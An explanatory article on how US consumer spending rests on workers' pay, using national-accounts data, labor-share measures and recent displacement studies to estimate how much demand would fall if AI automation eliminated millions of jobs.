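# How US consumer spending depends on paychecks, and how to estimate what losing them to automation would do to demand

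## How wages, spending and output are connected

Consumer spending makes up roughly two thirds of US gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what the economy produces in a given period, and most households pay for it with what they earn at work. When an employer replaces a worker with software or a machine, the worker loses a paycheck, the businesses where the worker shopped lose sales, and the employer keeps money it used to pay in wages. Economists who have studied artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the combined effect of these changes across millions of jobs. Some think mass automation could leave businesses short of customers. Others answer that the money has to end up with somebody, who will spend or invest it.

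The quantity to estimate is how much aggregate demand changes when automation takes away a given amount of workers' pay. Aggregate demand is total spending on US-produced goods and services by households, businesses, governments and foreigners. The arithmetic can be done by hand, but the answer will be wrong if it leaves out either the pay workers lose or the money their employers save. The national accounts, the government's books for the whole economy, cover both.

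### Two ways to add up the same output

The US accounts date from the Depression, when officials had only fragmentary figures on the economy and the Commerce Department commissioned the economist Simon Kuznets to estimate national income. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) is the handbook to their present form. One route to GDP is to add up what final buyers spend:

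GDP = C + I + G + NX

C is consumer spending, which official tables call personal consumption expenditures, or PCE. I is private investment, which covers new buildings, homes, equipment, software and research, plus any change in the stock of goods that businesses hold. Buying shares does not count, because it produces nothing new. G is what governments spend to provide services and to build or buy lasting assets. NX is exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because the other terms include spending on foreign goods. When an American buys a foreign-built car, for example, the purchase adds to C, and the matching entry under imports removes the foreign-made part.

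The other route is to add up the incomes and other costs that arise in production:

GDP = employment income + profits, interest and rent + taxes on production and imports, less subsidies + depreciation

Employment income, officially called "compensation of employees", covers wages, salaries and employer-paid benefits. Taxes on production include sales taxes, customs duties and property taxes. They exclude income tax because people pay it out of incomes already counted in the sum. Depreciation is the value that buildings and machines lose through wear and age.

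The example of a cotton shirt in CORE Econ's *Unit 3 Aggregate demand and the multiplier model*, a chapter of a free online textbook, shows why total spending equals total income. A grower sells raw cotton for $50, a cloth maker turns it into cloth worth $80, and a shirt maker sells the finished shirt for $100. The three firms add $50, $30 and $20 of value, which together equal the $100 the shopper paid. Each firm's share goes to its workers as wages or to its owners as profit, so total income is also $100. Suppose wages are $60 and profits are $40. If the cloth maker replaces $10 of weaving labor with a machine it already owns, wages fall to $50 and profits rise to $50. Total income is still $100, as long as someone still pays $100 for the shirt.

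Two bookkeeping conventions keep total income, spending and output equal. Profit is what remains after a firm has paid everyone else, so incomes always add up to the value of production. Goods that a firm makes but doesn't sell count as its own investment in inventories, so even unsold shirts count as spending.

In practice, the statisticians measure the two totals from different sources and get slightly different answers. They call the gap the statistical discrepancy and generally trust the spending data more. The gap in growth rates can be small. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent after inflation when measured by spending and 4.4 percent when measured by income.

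### One dollar from payroll to payroll

In a simplified example, a worker pays 20 cents of a dollar of wages in taxes, saves 5 cents and spends 75 cents at a supermarket. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Dollar* (2026), 47.1 cents of each dollar Americans spent on US-produced food to eat at home in 2024 became pay and benefits for workers along the supply chain. At that rate, the 75 cents become roughly 35 cents of pay for cashiers, truck drivers, packers and farmhands. The other 40 cents go to owners, to governments as taxes on output and to foreign suppliers. The same 75 cents spent at a restaurant would become about 44 cents of pay, because restaurant meals take more labor.

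Consumer spending that doesn't go into the next round of paychecks can still add to demand. The government may use tax revenue to pay a teacher or fund a benefit that the recipient spends. Owners spend part of what they receive. Money that goes abroad returns if foreigners use it to buy American goods.

The 5 cents of saving are the hardest to trace. The British economist John Maynard Keynes pointed out in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that nobody can save without acquiring an asset, which is either newly produced or given up by someone else. If the bank lends the 5 cents to a bakery that buys a new oven, the saving has paid for output. If the money instead buys an existing share from someone who keeps the proceeds in cash, no producer has sold anything.

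If the employer automates the job, the supermarket loses 75 cents of sales, which had funded 35 cents of other people's pay. But the employer still has the dollar it would have paid in wages, or has passed some of it to a software supplier. How much of the lost demand returns depends on what the new holders of that dollar buy and when they buy it.

### Disposable income, saving and the marginal dollar

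Households base their spending partly on disposable income, which is income from all sources, including government benefits, minus personal taxes. A household with $56,000 in wages, $4,000 in benefits and a $10,000 tax bill has a disposable income of $50,000. If it spends $48,000, it saves $2,000, or 4 percent, close to the national rate of 4.1 percent in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). People may spend out of both dividends and capital gains, but the accounts count only dividends as income, so a rise in the value of the household's shares would not change its disposable income.

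Suppose that this household's disposable income drops by $10,000 and it cuts its spending by $6,000, to $42,000. Its marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the change in spending for each dollar of income gained or lost, is 0.6. The household covers the other $4,000 by giving up its $2,000 of saving and withdrawing $2,000 from the bank. Anyone who used the household's average spending of 96 cents per dollar of income would have predicted a cut of $9,600.

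Keynes named the marginal propensity to consume (MPC) and took it as a general rule that when a community's income changes, its consumption changes in the same direction but by less. The MPC varies widely between households. CORE Econ assumes an average of 0.6, and suggests 0.8 or more for households with little wealth and a figure much closer to zero for wealthy ones. If automation moves income from households with little wealth to wealthy ones, the effect on demand depends more on this difference than on the average.

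### Why equal totals can settle at a lower level

There is always enough income to buy what the economy can produce, but nobody has to spend it. Income and spending always match in the official accounts because total spending there includes the goods that firms couldn't sell. Aggregate demand includes only the purchases that buyers plan to make.

A small economy without government or foreign trade shows the difference. It produces $100 of goods. Households spend $80 and save $20, and businesses spend $20 on new equipment. As in CORE Econ's example, each dollar of income gained or lost changes household spending by 60 cents. Then households decide to spend $5 less at any given income.

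| | Before | Just after the cut | Once firms have adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, equal to income | $100 | $100 | $87.50 |
| Household spending | $80 | $75 | $67.50 |
| Planned business investment | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Aggregate demand | $100 | $95 | $87.50 |
| Unsold goods added to inventories | $0 | $5 | $0 |
| Household saving | $20 | $25 | $20 |

In the middle column, the accounts balance because the $5 of unsold goods counts as investment. Firms did not want those goods left over, so they cut production. That lowers incomes, households cut spending again, and output keeps falling until it equals planned purchases at $87.50, where the accounts also balance. Households tried to save $25 but ended up saving the same $20 as before, out of a smaller income. Keynes wrote that such an effort "necessarily defeats itself". One person can save more without noticeably affecting his or her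 own income, but when everyone tries to, they reduce each other's incomes.

Automation could set off the same sequence without anyone becoming thriftier. If $10 moves from workers who would have spent $8 of it to owners who will spend $3, planned spending falls by $5. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models this shift. Workers in the model spend all their pay, so owners must spend all their income on consumption and investment for firms to sell everything they produce. If owners receive 40 percent of an output of $100, they must spend $40. If automation raises their share to 44 percent, they must spend $44 to keep output at $100. If they still spend only $40, output falls to about $91, because $40 is 44 percent of $91. Each firm that automates lowers its own costs without taking into account the sales that other firms lose. The paper does not predict a slump or call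 one the most likely outcome, and in its model the response of the central bank and the government can produce a boom instead.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas describes an extreme version in which the owners already have all they want and will not buy more, however low prices fall. Firms then cut both production and investment.

In February 2026 the financial newsletter Citrini Research published a fictional scenario of an AI crisis in 2028, with "Ghost GDP" that appears in the accounts but never circulates. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) also used the accounting identity in his reply, *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, arguing that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of somebody's income. That is correct, and it means GDP cannot rise while every kind of spending falls. Albrecht also argues that owners consume some of their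 gains and save the rest, and that their savings finance investment. But Keynes called it an error to infer that when an individual saves, total investment rises by the same amount. Some business has to want the new building or machine. Cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, which supports Albrecht's argument, but this is evidence about investment plans and does not follow from the identity.

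Albrecht also argues that cheaper production lowers prices, which attracts buyers. The small economy in the table leaves this out because CORE Econ assumes that firms respond to weak demand by producing less and keeping prices unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for the first months after sales fall but poor over a decade, so an estimate of lost demand needs a time period.

### The steps of the estimate

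The calculation starts with the amount of consumer spending that depends on employment income. The next step is to estimate how much income displaced workers lose after accounting for taxes, benefits and new jobs. Multiplying that loss by their marginal propensity to consume (MPC) gives the cut in their spending. Subtracting the extra spending by whoever receives the money that employers save gives the first-round effect. A multiplier, the final change in output divided by the first-round change in spending, then accounts for the further layoffs that lower sales cause. The last steps are to allow for the central bank's and government's responses, and to compare the result with past episodes in which many people lost income.

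A hypothetical example can be used to work through the numbers at each step. If automation replaces 5 million workers who each earn $80,000 a year, and output at first stays the same, workers lose $400 billion a year in pay. A larger version, with 20 million workers and $1.6 trillion in lost pay, helps show which steps change with scale. Each line of the example has a low and a high case, based on assumptions that make the fall in demand small or large.

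On the first day the two cases are identical. Employment income from the 5 million jobs is $400 billion a year lower, and the employers have $400 billion a year more, before they pay for the systems that now do the work. Whatever they pay for those systems is income to the suppliers. GDP has not changed by either measure. The displaced workers have not yet cut their spending, and the employers have not yet decided what to do with the money.

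## Measuring how much US spending rests on paychecks

US consumer spending ran at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the *Personal Consumption Expenditures* series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. The $400 billion in lost pay equals 1.8 percent of that, and the $1.6 trillion in the larger version equals 7.2 percent. These percentages don't estimate how much spending would fall, because much of what the accounts call consumer spending does not depend on wages.

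### The consumer share of GDP

Consumer spending made up 67.9 percent of GDP in 2024, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*. That share has probably changed little since. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 5.9 percent and GDP at 5.6 percent, both before adjustment for inflation. The GDP figure is the Bureau of Economic Analysis's first estimate.

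The share was lower for most of the postwar period. It fell from 64.1 percent in 1950 to 58.9 percent in 1967, then rose to 61.3 percent in 1980 and 66 percent in 2000. Since 2001 it has stayed between 66.6 and 68.6 percent.

Consumer spending can be a high share of GDP even when consumers are buying less. The highest share in the series, which begins in 1929, is 81.8 percent in 1932, near the bottom of the Depression. Households were buying less than before, but business investment had collapsed, so consumption made up more of GDP. The lowest share is 48.4 percent in 1944, when the government was buying much of the country's output for the war. If automation caused a slump in which investment fell faster than consumption, the consumer share would rise.

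### A share of GDP and a contribution to growth

News reports often say that consumers "drive" growth because they account for two thirds of GDP. The two thirds is a share of the level of output. What consumers add to growth also depends on how fast their spending is rising:

contribution to GDP growth ≈ share of GDP × growth rate of that spending

Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, in the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending rose at an annual rate of 3.8 percent after inflation and GDP rose at 3.4 percent. Consumer spending is about 68 percent of GDP, so it contributed about 2.6 percentage points of that growth. Business investment rose much faster, at 12.7 percent, but it is only about a seventh of GDP, so it added about 1.8 points. These two contributions add up to more than 3.4 points because imports rose,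 and exports and home building fell.

By this arithmetic, growth was "consumption-driven" in only some recent quarters. Consumer spending added 2.34 points in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.30 points in the fourth, according to the quarterly version of FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*, as it stood in May 2026. GDP grew by 0.5 percent in that fourth quarter, so without that contribution it would have shrunk. In the first quarter of 2026, GDP grew by 2.1 percent, with consumer spending contributing 0.37 points and private investment 1.35, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate* (2026). A month earlier, the official estimate of the consumer contribution had been 0.95 points. Consumer spending was about 68 percent of GDP throughout these quarters.

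Consumer spending contributed 1.80 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2025, compared with 2.00 points in 2024, according to the annual version of FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*, as of February 2026. That is ordinary for a year of moderate growth, and it fits the view in Axios' *GDP report is a much-needed vote of confidence for the economy* (2025) that consumers lifted third-quarter growth more than a surge of AI investment did. The later estimate for that quarter, which raised GDP growth to 4.3 percent, revised both consumer spending and investment upward. Investment has mattered more in 2026.

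The investment figures overstate what AI has added to US output, however, because many of the servers in American data centers are imported, and buying an imported server adds nothing to GDP. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports that net imports of large computers reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. The consumption figures may understate AI's effect, because they don't show where buyers got their money, and some of their spending may exist only because of AI. *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, estimates that AI firms' investment and the spending that rising share prices encourage were together adding over a percentage point to growth.

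### What the accounts count as consumption

Some consumer spending involves no payment by the consumer. The largest part is imputed rent, the rent homeowners would pay if they were renting their own homes. The national accounts treat these owners as landlords who rent to themselves, so someone whose house would rent for $2,000 a month adds $24,000 a year to consumer spending without paying anyone. Imputed rent makes up a little over a tenth of consumer spending, and it doesn't fall when an owner is laid off unless the owner moves out and leaves the house empty.

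Health care, by contrast, involves actual payments, but most of the money comes from someone other than the patient. When Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pays for a hip replacement, the accounts record a government benefit to the household and then a purchase of health care by the household, so the operation counts as consumer spending (C), not government spending (G). Employers' insurance premiums are recorded as employment income and help pay for care that also counts as consumption. Health care services make up about a sixth of consumer spending. Spending on them rose at an annual rate of 7.4 percent, before adjusting for inflation, in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026).

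A worker with employer-paid insurance who loses a job can lose the coverage along with the paycheck, while a retiree's Medicare coverage doesn't depend on current wages. Households pay directly for roughly three quarters of consumer spending. The rest is imputed rent and the care that insurers and governments pay for.

About a tenth of consumer spending pays for imports, counting foreign parts and materials in products made in the United States. If households cut their spending by $100, US output at first falls by about $90, and foreign producers lose the rest.

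These conventions make it harder to compare countries. World Bank figures for the early 2020s put household consumption at about 40 percent of GDP in China, a little over half in Germany and about 55 percent in Japan. Part of the gap with the United States is real, because Chinese households receive a smaller part of their country's income than American ones do and save much more of it. But Germany and Japan count most health care that public insurance pays for as government consumption, while the United States counts it as household consumption, which raises the US share relative to theirs.

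Germany also shows why the consumer share is a poor guide to how much an economy depends on wages. German employees receive at least as large a share of national output as American employees do, but Germany's consumer share is about 15 percentage points lower.

### Where household income comes from

Households pay for their spending from several kinds of income, which automation threatens to different degrees. In round numbers for 2024, the Bureau of Economic Analysis divides personal income (household income before income tax) as follows.

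| Source | Share of personal income | If an employer automates the recipient's job |
|---|---|---|
| Employment income | about 61% | Stops |
| Government benefits | about 18% | Continue, and may rise |
| Interest and dividends | about 16% | Continue |
| Income of business owners and the self-employed | about 8% | Continues, unless customers leave |
| Rent, including imputed rent | about 4% | Continues |
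| Less contributions to social insurance | about −8% | Fall with pay |

Employment income includes the payroll taxes that employers pay on their workers' behalf, which households never receive. The last line subtracts these taxes, along with workers' own contributions to Social Security and similar programs. The shares add up to 99 percent because of rounding.

Employment is by far the largest source of personal income, but the other sources, which make up about 46 percent of it, would mostly continue if job income stopped. The mix varies widely among households, from retired couples who may have no employment income to young families who may have no other kind.

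Saving also weakens the link between income and spending. In October 2026, disposable income rose by 0.8 percent but consumer spending rose by only 0.3 percent, and higher prices accounted for all of that 0.3 percent. The saving rate rose from 3.6 percent to 4.1 percent that month (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Half a percentage point of disposable income is about $120 billion a year, almost a third of the lost pay in the smaller example.

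Total personal saving in October was $1.00 trillion at an annual rate, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In principle, households as a group could lose $400 billion of income and keep spending the same amount by letting the saving rate fall to about 2.5 percent. A loss of $1.6 trillion would exceed everything they save, so they would have to sell assets, borrow or spend less. Even the $400 billion loss would probably reduce spending somewhat, because the people who do most of the saving are not the ones who would lose their jobs.

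High share prices can also lower the measured saving rate, because the accounts leave capital gains out of income but subtract the taxes people pay on them. A household that sells shares at a profit, pays the tax and spends the rest appears to be saving less, although it may be richer than it was a year ago. A low saving rate may therefore reflect families struggling to pay their bills, or shareholders who feel they can afford to spend.

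### Two measures of the labor share

The labor share is the part of total income or output that goes to workers. The press often cites two official versions, which cover different workers and different output.

| | Nonfarm business measure | Share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|---|
| Published by | Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) | Commerce Department data |
| Counts as labor income | Employees' pay and benefits, plus estimated pay for the self-employed | Employees' pay and benefits only |
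| Divides it by | Output of nonfarm businesses, about 76% of GDP | All income from production in the United States |
| Latest figure | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Earlier figure | 63.9% (first quarter of 2000) | 58% (1980) |

A plumber who owns a business might work 2,000 hours a year and earn $90,000. If employees of businesses receive an average of $40 an hour in pay and benefits, BLS counts $80,000 of the plumber's earnings as labor income and the other $10,000 as a return on the business. The measure based on gross domestic income counts none of the $90,000 as labor income.

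Reports in early 2026 that the BLS measure had hit a record low were correct. The first estimate for the first quarter was 54.1 percent, as Hiring Lab (2026), the research group of the job site Indeed, noted at the time. In June, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised it to 53.7 percent, still the lowest since the series began in 1947. The measure fell further in the second quarter, to 52.8 percent, according to the September edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It probably fell again in the third quarter, because prices in the economy rose while unit labor costs, or what businesses pay workers for each unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

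The 52.8 percent is labor's share of nonfarm business output, although *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) describes it as labor's share of GDP. Nonfarm business output is 76 percent of GDP and leaves out government, nonprofits, farms and owner-occupied housing. Workers in nonfarm businesses therefore receive 52.8 percent of that 76 percent, or about 40 percent of GDP. The rest of labor income goes to teachers, soldiers, nonprofit hospital staff and others.

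The labor share of income for the whole economy has also fallen. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) puts it at 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and reports that corporate profits rose from 7.2 percent of income in 1980 to 11.7 percent in that quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that the labor share was 49.6 percent a year later, and that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of US income.

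Some of the decline reflects a change in how business owners' income is classified. For example, the owner of a consulting firm who takes $300,000 as salary might reorganize the firm to save tax and take the same money as a share of its profits. The accounts would then record profit instead of employment income, although the owner does the same work. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by the economist Jared Bernstein, reports an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that such changes explain about a third of the fall in the labor share of corporations since 2000. These owners presumably still spend this income as they did before, so that part of the decline is weak evidence of a change in demand.

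A falling labor share also doesn't show that machines are replacing workers. The share falls whenever pay per hour grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay and benefits in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 2.6 percent and productivity at 1.4 percent, so unit labor costs rose at a rate of 1.2 percent. Businesses' prices rose at a rate of 7.4 percent. That gap of about 6 percent a year, or 1.5 percent in one quarter, would lower the labor share from 53.7 percent to about 52.9 percent, almost exactly the decline that occurred. Hours worked rose slightly. The labor share fell that quarter mainly because prices rose faster than pay, during a period of high oil prices.

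Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the longer decline mostly predate the AI boom. The cause matters less for an estimate of lost demand than the decline itself, because workers' pay can finance less consumption when they receive a smaller share of the country's income.

### Baker's ratio of pay to consumption

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, compares labor compensation with consumer spending, and Wilkins reports his figures in *Tech CEOs Say AI Is Ushering in an Age of Abundance*. From 2013 until the pandemic, labor compensation equaled 75 to 76 percent of consumer spending. By the second half of 2025 it was below 72 percent. Baker estimates that this drop leaves about $1 trillion a year of consumer spending that wages no longer support, and he warns that losing that spending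 could cause a recession.

The $1 trillion can be reconstructed from the ratio of pay to consumer spending. In the third quarter of 2025, consumer spending ran at an annual rate of $21.0 trillion, and pay equaled 72 percent of that, or $15.1 trillion. At the old ratio of 75.5 percent, the same pay would have gone with spending of only $20.0 trillion, about $1 trillion less.

The level of the ratio depends on what counts as pay. Dividing the 51.4 percent of income that went to employees in that quarter by the consumer share of about 68 percent gives 76 percent, well above Baker's figure. Baker may have left out some employment income, such as employers' payroll taxes, and later revisions may have changed the data. It is clearer that the ratio is falling. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending rose by 6.1 percent before adjusting for inflation, while the total wage bill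 rose by 4.2 percent, according to Baker. Employment income fell from about 95 percent of consumer spending in 1980 to about 73 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

Wages pay for less than 73 percent of consumption, because workers owe taxes on their pay and save some of it. The ratio could fall because retirees are receiving more in benefits, households are saving less, or shareholders are spending some of their gains. Wilkins attributes the whole gap to the AI boom. Baker himself is more careful about the third quarter, saying that people are drawing on savings to some extent and that higher-income households are "likely" spending because of stock gains. Bivens cites the usual estimate that each dollar of stock wealth adds about 2 cents of spending. At that rate, it would take $50 trillion of gains to explain $1 trillion of consumption.

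Baker's ratio is a useful warning that consumption can keep growing for some time while pay stagnates, so anyone looking for automation's effects in monthly spending figures could miss them.

### Who does the spending

The share of consumption that rests on paychecks also depends on which households spend the most. Moody's Analytics, a forecasting firm, estimated in early 2025 that the highest-earning tenth of households, those with incomes of about $250,000 or more, accounted for 49.7 percent of consumer spending, up from about 36 percent three decades earlier. Journalists have repeated the figure widely, usually as "half of all spending".

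Moody's estimates that spending indirectly, by combining a Federal Reserve survey of families' incomes and wealth with the Fed's accounts of what all households own and owe. It uses changes in each income group's wealth to estimate how much the group saves, and counts the rest of the group's income as spending. Any error in the saving estimate therefore causes an equal error in the spending estimate. Suppose the top tenth receives $45 of every $100 of household income and saves $12, so it spends $33. If the method estimates only $2 of saving, it will put spending at $43.

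Household surveys give a much lower figure. In the BLS Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2023, the top fifth of households by income accounted for about 39 percent of spending, and the top tenth for closer to a quarter. This survey probably errs in the other direction, because very rich households are hard to recruit and tend to underreport, and total spending in the survey falls well short of the total in the national accounts.

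Official data on income distribution provide a check on both. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that the top tenth of households receives between a third and two fifths of disposable income. Suppose the top tenth receives $37 of every $100, and all households together spend $96. If the top tenth accounts for half of that spending, it spends $48, which is $11 more than its income. The other nine tenths would then have to save $15 of their $63, or almost a quarter. That is hard to believe, because most of those households report having little left over. Capital gains could close some of the gap, since the Fed's survey counts realized gains as income and the national accounts do not. The evidence fits a top-tenth share of spending between 25 and 40 percent better than a share of half.

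Even if Moody's is right that the top tenth of households account for half of consumption, some of that spending depends on paychecks rather than wealth. Many households with incomes of $250,000 consist of two people with well-paid jobs who would cut back if they lost them, which is why the Citrini scenario emphasizes white-collar spending. Two of the $80,000 workers in the example living together would still be well below the Moody's threshold, so their spending is part of the other nine tenths' total. If those households account for only half of consumption, or about $11 trillion, a $400 billion loss is 3.6 percent of what they spend, twice its share of the national total. Shops and landlords that serve them would lose proportionately more than the economy as a whole.

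### From two thirds of GDP to the spending that pay finances

Consumption is two thirds of GDP, but not all of that spending depends on wages. If it did, the consumer share of GDP would have moved with the labor share. Instead, the BLS labor share fell by 11 points between 2000 and mid-2026, while the consumer share was about 2 points higher in 2024 than in 2000.

A better estimate starts with employment income and works out how much spending it finances. Employees' pay and benefits equal 49.6 percent of gross domestic income. If workers spent every dollar of it, they would finance consumption worth about half of GDP. If they spend 75 cents of each dollar, as in the simplified supermarket shopper example, and the rest goes to taxes and saving, they finance consumption worth about 37 percent of GDP, or 55 percent of consumer spending. That range is wide, but all of it is well below two thirds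 of GDP. Some of this spending goes to foreign producers, so the share of US output that depends on it is smaller still.

In the running example, we can use the same two assumptions to estimate how much consumer spending the lost pay had financed. In the low case, workers spent 75 cents of each dollar they earned. In the high case, the $80,000 is take-home pay, and they spent all of it.

| | 5 million workers | 20 million workers |
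|---|---|---|
| Lost pay per year | $400 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| Spending it financed, low case | $300 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| As a share of consumer spending | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Spending it financed, high case | $400 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| As a share of consumer spending | 1.8% | 7.2% |

These amounts would disappear only if displaced workers received no benefits, found no new jobs, had no savings and bought nothing.

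## Setting the size of the income loss

Someone who loses an $80,000 job usually loses less than $80,000 of income. Taxes fall along with pay, unemployment benefits may cover part of the gap, and most people eventually find other work. For the running example, the loss of disposable income is:

lost disposable income = workers × pay × (1 − tax rate) × (1 − income replacement share)

The income replacement share is the fraction of lost income that benefits or a new job replaces. If 5 million workers each lose $80,000 a year in pay, with a tax rate of 25 percent and a replacement share of 30 percent, the income loss is $210 billion a year, a little over half of the $400 billion in lost pay. The replacement share is the hardest input to choose because it depends on how the jobs disappear and how many other jobs are available.

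### How many workers, at what pay and how fast

In November 2026, 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, or 4.0 percent of the labor force, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which copies its figures from BLS. That puts the labor force at about 172 million. If 5 million more people lost their jobs at once and kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise to about 6.9 percent. If 20 million did, it would reach about 15.6 percent, above the pandemic peak of 14.8 percent in April 2020.

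Average pay in private companies is $38.10 an hour for a 34.4-hour week, or about $68,000 a year, according to the same release. At that pay, losing 5 million jobs would cost workers about $340 billion. The example assumes higher pay because AI mostly affects office work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs earned 47 percent more on average than workers in jobs with no exposure. But the clearest changes so far affect people in their early twenties, who typically earn less than $80,000.

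Speed matters because displaced workers can find new jobs while others are still losing theirs:

jobs' worth of pay missing ≈ workers displaced per year × years each spends out of work

Suppose employers displace 1 million workers a year for five years, and each needs a year to find a job that pays as well as the old one. About 1 million are out of work at any time, so the missing pay is $80 billion a year. If none of them ever finds work, the missing pay rises to $400 billion a year by the end of the fifth year. US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so another million a year would add about 5 percent to layoffs. If all 5 million layoffs came in a single quarter, they would about double that quarter's total.

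### Layoffs, unfilled jobs and lower wages

An employer can eliminate an $80,000 job by laying off the person who does it, or by waiting until that person retires and hiring nobody. Either way, total pay is $80,000 a year lower than it would have been. After a layoff, a household loses a salary it had budgeted around, and the worker may qualify for unemployment insurance. When a retiree's job goes unfilled, the loss falls on whoever would have been hired.

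A graduate might take a $35,000 job in a café without ever learning that an $80,000 job would otherwise have existed. The graduate loses $45,000 a year, and unemployment insurance covers none of it. By the usual definition, the graduate is not a displaced worker. The effect on spending is harder to see because the graduate never earned the higher salary, so spending grows less than it otherwise would have instead of falling.

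Employers can also keep all their workers and pay them less. If 50 million people each earn $8,000 a year less than they would have without automation, they lose a combined $400 billion a year even though nobody becomes unemployed. Unemployment insurance doesn't cover that loss either.

### Gross displacement and net job losses

Gross displacement is the number of jobs that automation eliminates. The net change in employment also counts the jobs that appear elsewhere. If employers automate 5 million jobs and 3 million of the displaced workers take jobs that nobody else would have filled, employment falls by 2 million. If those 3 million instead take jobs that other applicants would have filled, employment still falls by 5 million, but some of the people left without work are those other applicants.

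*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah 2026) simulates a labor market with 300 people and 25 firms. AI systems enter the market, apply for the same jobs as people and cost 70 percent of a human wage. In a typical run, firms dismiss about 22 people. Of those, 94 percent find work again at some point, and about four are out of work at the end. But about 12 fewer people have jobs than in runs without AI, because AI systems fill jobs that people would otherwise have taken.

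The result depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points if they buy little more, but by only 0.3 points if they buy a lot more, because firms then expand. The parameters are invented, so these numbers aren't forecasts, but they show why a high rate of reemployment among dismissed workers is weak evidence that total employment has recovered.

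EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* is more optimistic about the net effect, citing research in which productivity growth reduces job growth in its own sector but creates jobs in others. Those new jobs depend on someone spending the gains from higher productivity. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labor economist Guy Berger (2026) expects large gross disruption but a small net effect on employment. Even if the net effect is small, workers who change jobs may take pay cuts.

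The running example starts from gross displacement and accounts for new jobs through the replacement share. The net change in employment already includes new jobs, so an estimate that starts from it would count them twice if the replacement share included them too.

### What the job figures show in late 2026

The unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0 percent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate could fall despite the job losses because the labor force shrank, by about 178,000 people that month and 1 million over the year, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. People who retire or give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. The low rate is good evidence that there aren't millions of laid-off workers searching for jobs, but it is much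 weaker evidence about people whom employers never hired.

The best-known study of those people is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which the three Stanford economists updated in August. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much a language model could speed up the work and divided them into five groups.

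Overall employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

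Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Base pay has hardly changed.

The 19 percent is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI. The decline in exposed occupations took about 6 percentage points off employment among 22-to-25-year-olds, but growth in other occupations made up most of that, and the group's total employment fell by only 1.9 percent. This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar levels of education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths also falls from 18 points to 9, which is only marginally distinguishable from zero. That might mean the job market is weak for graduates in general, or that AI mainly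 affects the jobs graduates do.

The ADP sample contains few small firms, and its gap is larger than the one in national surveys. The economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes most of the difference between the two gaps to education, health care and public administration.

*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg 2026) describes a July 2026 essay by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. McCrory saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market and did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. He found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate, compared with workers in less exposed jobs. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI, but the finding contradicts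 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

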